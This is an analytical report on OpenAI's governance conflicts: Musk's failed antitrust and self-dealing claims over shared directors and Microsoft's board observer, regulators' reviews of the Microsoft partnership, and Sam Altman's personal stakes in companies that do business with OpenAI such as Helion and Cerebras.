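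On 10 January 2025, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), without formally joining either side. It argued that nobody can avoid Section 8 by sitting on a competitor's board as an observer. The agencies wrote that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", a slightly narrower position than law firms reported when they said the agencies had declared that the law covers observers. The agencies took no position on whether Templeton was a director.

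The agencies also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a Section 8 case. In *TRW v. FTC*, the appeals court allowed the case to continue in 1981 even though the director had resigned and given sworn assurances about his future conduct. The agencies added that after a director leaves, the other company still has the information it gained. If Microsoft still held sensitive information about OpenAI's plans, competition could suffer for as long as that information stayed useful.

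The government's view of observers had support from both parties. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), whom Donald Trump had already chosen to lead the FTC, supported the filing with his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak, objecting only to a separate argument about unfair competition. Ferguson's reasons went beyond the law, as he also welcomed the filing as a defence of Musk after what he called the commission's "multi-year war" against him.

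At a February 2025 hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about Hoffman's and Templeton's roles, Fortune (2025) reported. But on 4 March she refused the injunction and dismissed the Section 8 claim. She did not decide whether an observer counts as a director, or whether either tie had been illegal.

Gonzalez Rogers based her decision on standing, which requires a plaintiff to have a present or threatened injury when the claim begins. By 14 November 2024 Templeton had been gone for four months and Hoffman for more than a year and a half. Musk's side relied on a 1953 Supreme Court case, *United States v. W.T. Grant*, in which a director's resignation did not end a lawsuit over shared directors. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the director in that case had resigned after the government sued, whereas here "there was no claim to moot." The rule stops a defendant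 from escaping a valid case by changing its behaviour, but it doesn't apply when the behaviour stopped before the claim began.

*TRW* was harder for her to distinguish, because the FTC had filed its complaint after the director resigned. She concluded that following it would conflict with later Supreme Court decisions, particularly *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), which requires a plaintiff to show a present or threatened injury at the start of the suit.

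Musk's side also argued that the companies might share a director again, citing articles and interviews suggesting that Hoffman had been unhappy to leave OpenAI's board. The judge replied that his unhappiness did not make his return likely, and that Musk's side had given no concrete evidence that antitrust suspicion prompted the resignation.

Her reasoning on standing is careful, but the order did not discuss the agencies' argument that Microsoft could still benefit from what it had learned. That benefit could have been a continuing injury if xAI had produced evidence of it. Musk lost little in practice, however, because the remedy for violating Section 8, as Cadwalader notes, is merely to end the shared directorship, and both ties had ended before he made the claim.

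MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reports that Hoffman and Templeton asked to leave the case in April 2025, arguing that the judge had already rejected the Section 8 claim. But on 22 May xAI included the claim again in the new complaint, and asked for triple damages as well as an injunction. Damages compensate for past injuries, so xAI could seek them whether or not Templeton was still in her seat, but it would have to show that the shared directors had harmed it. Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reports that the judge had meanwhile put the antitrust claims on hold so that Musk's claims about OpenAI's nonprofit status could go to trial first.

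In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers allowed jurors in that trial to consider whether Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft must have known about those duties, partly because of Hoffman's two board seats.

Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the nine jurors unanimously found, after about two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. The jury was advisory, as DW explained, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

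The verdict left the antitrust claims open. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the trial had made them harder to prove, and quoted the judge's remark that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry." The remark weakens a claim that Microsoft and OpenAI monopolised the market, but it weakens the Section 8 claim less, because that claim requires the two companies to be competitors.

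On 1 July, MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge had chosen a federal judge from Alabama as mediator. Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead to a hearing of the antitrust claims, though they doubted his chances. Neither the appointment nor the order settled whether Hoffman's or Templeton's position had violated Section 8.

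### What competition authorities decided about the partnership

The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority mainly asked whether the partnership amounted to a merger. Microsoft's money and contracts mattered more to that question than its observer seat on the board.

Vestager announced on 28 June 2024 that the European Commission could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules, because it had concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. She said the Commission would still look at whether exclusive terms in the companies' agreements harmed competitors, which falls under a different part of EU law.

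The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took longer, from December 2023 to March 2025. It found that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019, which in UK law means the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. Microsoft had not since gained control, so the authority had no new merger to investigate. It warned that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns. The decision came the day after Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's injunction, and it too depended on whether the authority could hear the case.

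In the US, the FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI alongside Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, its staff described how such deals could give large cloud companies sensitive information and make AI developers dependent on them, but did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The same month, China Daily (2025) reported that the FTC was also investigating potentially anticompetitive conduct at Microsoft.

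### Microsoft's influence without a seat

In November 2023, before it had an observer on OpenAI's board, Microsoft had more power over the outcome of Altman's dismissal than a board vote could have given it. After the board dismissed him, Nadella offered him a job and said Microsoft would take his colleagues too. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to follow him, which would have left the board overseeing a company with almost no staff.

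Giving up the observer seat did not affect Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and it held shares in OpenAI Group. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which gave OpenAI more freedom to choose other suppliers.

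A group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed the group's antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

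## Do board ties pose the same problem as leaders' personal stakes?

Hoffman, D'Angelo and Microsoft's observer all worked for or helped to run another company, while Sam Altman's conflicts of interest come mostly from his personal investments. On 12 May 2026, Elon Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

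### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

The table covers the three holdings that have drawn the most attention, along with Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by the end of 2025.

| Company | Value of Altman's stake | Business with OpenAI | Altman's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (nuclear fusion) | About $1.7 billion at the end of 2025 | Agreements in 2024 and 2026 on future power | Suggested working together; says he recused himself from the decision and final terms |
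| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million at the end of 2025 | Research partnership | No specific recusal reported |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million at the end of 2025 | Computing contract worth $20 billion | No specific recusal reported |
| Reddit (online forums) | More than $600 million when it listed in 2024 | Data deal worth $200 million, May 2024 | Took part in negotiations; the board approved the terms |

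Altman also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe.

Helion is by far Altman's largest holding on the list. He first invested in 2015, became its chairman, and put $375 million into its $500 million funding round in 2021. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro, according to Fortune (2024). He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. When the companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

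Molo asked Altman what recusal had meant in practice. Altman answered that it covered the decision to go ahead and the final approval of terms, GeekWire reported. That left him free to propose the partnership. He also testified that finding energy and computing power took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, and for years he did this while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

Altman's most worrying proposal was for OpenAI to invest in Helion. The House Oversight Committee, citing press reports, wrote to him on 8 May 2026 that he had proposed investing roughly $500 million at a valuation of about $35 billion. That was more than six times Helion's previous valuation. Some employees avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they worried that their messages would end up in court. OpenAI turned down the investment but obtained a right to buy power from Helion, according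 to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, while OpenAI and Helion were discussing a much larger power deal. He wrote that he would keep his financial interest and "still be recused from negotiations", according to Business Today (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* reported that the companies were discussing 5 gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Helion had no revenue at the time.

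On 4 June, Helion (2026) announced that investors led by Thrive Capital had valued it at $15.5 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* then valued Altman's stake at about $4.1 billion, according to a hostile Chinese-language summary, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026).

At the $35 billion valuation, Altman's stake of roughly a third would have been worth over $10 billion on paper. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 percent of Helion, a share worth only about $220 million at June's valuation. The June price is an imperfect guide, because OpenAI's refusal may have lowered it and Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI. Still, OpenAI was probably right to say no, which counts in favour of its safeguards.

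Cerebras is a weaker example of self-dealing than the size of its OpenAI contract suggests. Wallstreetcn reported that Altman's stake had risen more than sixfold by June 2026, which would make it worth about $20 million. OpenAI stood to gain far more. Its agreements could give it up to 10 percent of Cerebras, partly in return for a $1 billion loan, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026). When Cerebras listed its shares, Weinberg's *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* reported that OpenAI's gain could eventually exceed $5 billion. That gain doesn't settle whether another supplier would have been better. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and D'Angelo also hold Cerebras shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

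Altman called his part in the Reddit deal "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". He said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that other people were in the room. These are sensible precautions, but he helped negotiate the contract, which isn't recusal in the usual sense.

### Altman's defence and the official inquiries

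Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests, as Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin reported in *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* (2026). But some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they knew too little about his investments. Taylor was testifying about the later board, so both accounts could be true.

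Altman still holds no OpenAI shares directly. In an interview published in October 2026, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He now thinks going without shares was a mistake, partly because it made people trust him less.

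In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to examine OpenAI's listing documents closely. They wrote that Altman's finances had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance and accused him of a history of self-dealing. The SEC declined to comment.

The House committee is investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to raise the value of companies they hold shares in. Its chairman, James Comer, is a Republican who supported Musk's work in government, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. Politics may explain some of the interest in Altman, but his holdings are documented in court records. Neither letter is a finding that he broke the law.

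### A worked example

Suppose an OpenAI leader owns 10 percent of a company that sells OpenAI cooling equipment. OpenAI pays $120 million for equipment that it could have bought elsewhere for $100 million. The supplier makes an extra $20 million at OpenAI's expense, and the leader's share is roughly $2 million before tax, a tenth of what OpenAI lost.

The leader could gain much more if the contract raises investors' valuation of the supplier. If investors expect the supplier to earn the extra $20 million every year and value it at ten times its annual profit, its value rises by $200 million and the leader's stake by $20 million. A leader who also owned 10 percent of OpenAI would bear some of the cost of the overpayment, but one with no OpenAI shares, like Altman, would bear none.

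Suppose an unpaid OpenAI director runs a rival chatbot company and learns from board papers that OpenAI will launch a new assistant on 1 June. The rival moves its launch forward to May and wins customers who would otherwise have waited for OpenAI's. OpenAI may never discover why the rival launched early, and nobody can say how much the information was worth.

An observer from a large investor hears the same date. She earns the same salary whatever she does with the information, but her job is to look after her employer's interests. If she reports the date to her manager, she may be doing what her employer expects.

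| | Leader with shares in a supplier | Director who runs a rival | Observer for an investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | The leader, and the supplier's other owners | The rival, and the director through any shares in it | The employer |
| What might OpenAI lose? | Money through bad terms, or a better supplier | Secrets and independent judgment | Secrets and frank discussion |
| Power over the decision | Great, if the leader runs OpenAI | One vote, plus persuasion | No vote, only persuasion |
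| Does recusal work? | Yes, if it covers choosing and negotiating | Only if it covers papers as well as votes | Only if the observer leaves the room and does not see the papers |
| Main law | Duty of loyalty and rules on self-dealing | Duty of loyalty and Section 8 | Confidentiality agreements, and possibly Section 8 |

A chief executive's power over staff makes recusal harder than the table suggests. Altman can leave the room when the board votes on Helion, but the managers who prepare the proposal still work for him and know what he owns. The employees who avoided the Slack channel may have worried about this. An ordinary director has much less influence over staff but more opportunity to use OpenAI's information at another company.

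The laws also leave different gaps. Section 8, the antitrust rule on shared directors, does not apply to Altman's shares in Helion, because it covers posts rather than shareholdings and the two companies do not compete. Self-dealing rules apply only to transactions, so they do not cover a director who just reads about a competitor's plans.

### Do shared directors harm competition?

In 2011 Italy banned people from sitting on the boards of competing banks. In *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), Guglielmo Barone, Fabiano Schivardi and Enrico Sette used the ban to measure how shared directors affect interest rates. They compared loans to the same business from banks that had shared directors before the ban and banks that had not. After the ban, the banks that had shared directors cut their rates by 0.14 percentage points relative to the others,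 which would save the borrower €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan.

These banks' rates also became more varied, as one would expect if the banks had been coordinating. Because the law forced the ties to end, the result is more convincing than a comparison of companies with and without shared directors, which may differ in many other ways.

In the working paper *Do Board Connections between Product Market Peers Impede Competition?*, Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Renping Li and Alminas Žaldokas found that listed American companies' gross margins rose by 0.8 percentage points after the companies formed new board connections with competitors. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a company's products. Companies choose these connections, so other changes in their business might explain part of the rise.

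Neither study is much evidence of whether Hoffman or D'Angelo harmed OpenAI. Banks sell similar loans and can easily match each other's rates, whereas AI companies also compete over what their models can do, and their products change every few months. The studies also measure harm to customers, who paid more while the connected companies appear to have profited, but the worry about a director with divided loyalties is that OpenAI itself will lose. The research is therefore more relevant to Microsoft, where the antitrust concern was that two competitors might coordinate, than to the suspicion that D'Angelo voted to protect Poe.

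### Are they the same problem?

The best reason to treat board ties and personal stakes as the same problem is the duty of loyalty, because a director's motive for breaching it hardly matters. A director who hides a cheaper offer is disloyal whether he does it to benefit his own shareholding or his employer.

Many people also have both kinds of tie. D'Angelo runs Quora and presumably owns a good deal of it. Altman sits on the board of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company in which OpenAI invested in January 2026. His spokesman says he owns no shares in it, but he still owes the company a duty as a director. In that respect his position is more like Taylor's at Sierra than his own at Helion.

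One argument for treating board ties and leaders' personal stakes differently is that the harm from a personal stake is easier to prevent or repair. An outside expert can check the price of a contract before OpenAI signs it, and a court can order a leader to pay money back. But once a rival learns a launch date through a director, nobody can undo the disclosure. A director with ties to a competitor may also bring useful knowledge, whereas a chief executive's private shares in a supplier bring OpenAI little benefit.

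Both problems involve divided loyalty, but the case for treating them differently is more convincing. A rule against overpaying suppliers would not have addressed Hoffman's conflict, and keeping board papers from Altman would do little about his stake in Helion. On the public evidence, Altman's stakes are now the more serious conflict, because they are so large and he has so much control over OpenAI's choice of partners. A director running a close competitor could still do more damage if the company's most valuable asset were a secret.

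### Why the self-dealing claim failed

In his federal lawsuit, Musk tried to challenge OpenAI's deals with its leaders' companies. He and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, asked the court to stop OpenAI from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest. They relied on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers a charity's transactions in which one of its directors has such an interest. The main exemption protects a deal that is fair to the charity, if the other directors know about the interest and approve the deal after looking for better terms.

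Section 5233 limits who can sue. The state attorney general can, and if the attorney general is also a party, so can the charity, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general has authorised. Musk and Zilis did not belong to any of these groups. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 4 March 2025 that being former members was not enough, and the attorney general had not replied to their request for permission to sue.

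The judge dismissed the claim because Musk had no legal standing to bring it, and did not decide whether any deal was improper. Unlike the claim about shared directors, this one did not depend on timing.

The restriction protects charities from lawsuits by competitors and disgruntled former members, but it leaves enforcement largely to the attorney general and to insiders, who may have approved the deal themselves. A future plaintiff would face another difficulty because section 5233 covers the charity's own transactions, and OpenAI's business, not the charity, signs the contracts with suppliers.

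### Who checks the directors?

All of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are also directors of OpenAI Group. If the Foundation reviewed the Cerebras contract and Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves, seven of the nine remaining directors would also be on the board of OpenAI Group, which signed the contract. Kolter and Christiano could object but not outvote the other seven.

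*OpenAI Report Card* calls this a "structural conflict of interest", because the same people must protect the charity's mission and look after the business's investors. It says the Foundation met the minimum requirements of its agreement with California but not their intent. The review's organisers had argued in a May 2026 letter to the state's attorney general that the structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight.

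OpenAI's answer is that the nonprofit remains in charge. Altman said in his October interview that this would still be true after a stock market listing, and that the mission would take priority over returns if the two conflicted. That promise does not cover how directors would review their own decisions.

The overlap has a practical advantage. Directors who sit on OpenAI Group's board see its contracts and can question its managers, whereas a separate Foundation board might learn about problems late, as the directors of 2023 complained they had. But this access helps more with overseeing Altman's investments than with resolving a conflict between the Foundation and the business, because the directors owe duties to both.

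Much of the outside checking therefore falls to public officials. California's attorney general can enforce charity law and the conditions of the restructuring, and Delaware's attorney general also negotiated conditions. The House committee can demand documents and hold hearings but cannot cancel a contract. OpenAI Group's shareholders may be able to sue its directors on the company's behalf, though outsiders would first need to know about a suspicious deal.

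A stock market listing would make that easier, because US rules require listed companies to disclose most transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. Altman has put off the listing until 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Investors would then learn more about deals with companies like Helion, but they still couldn't know which of OpenAI's plans D'Angelo had read before making a decision at Quora.
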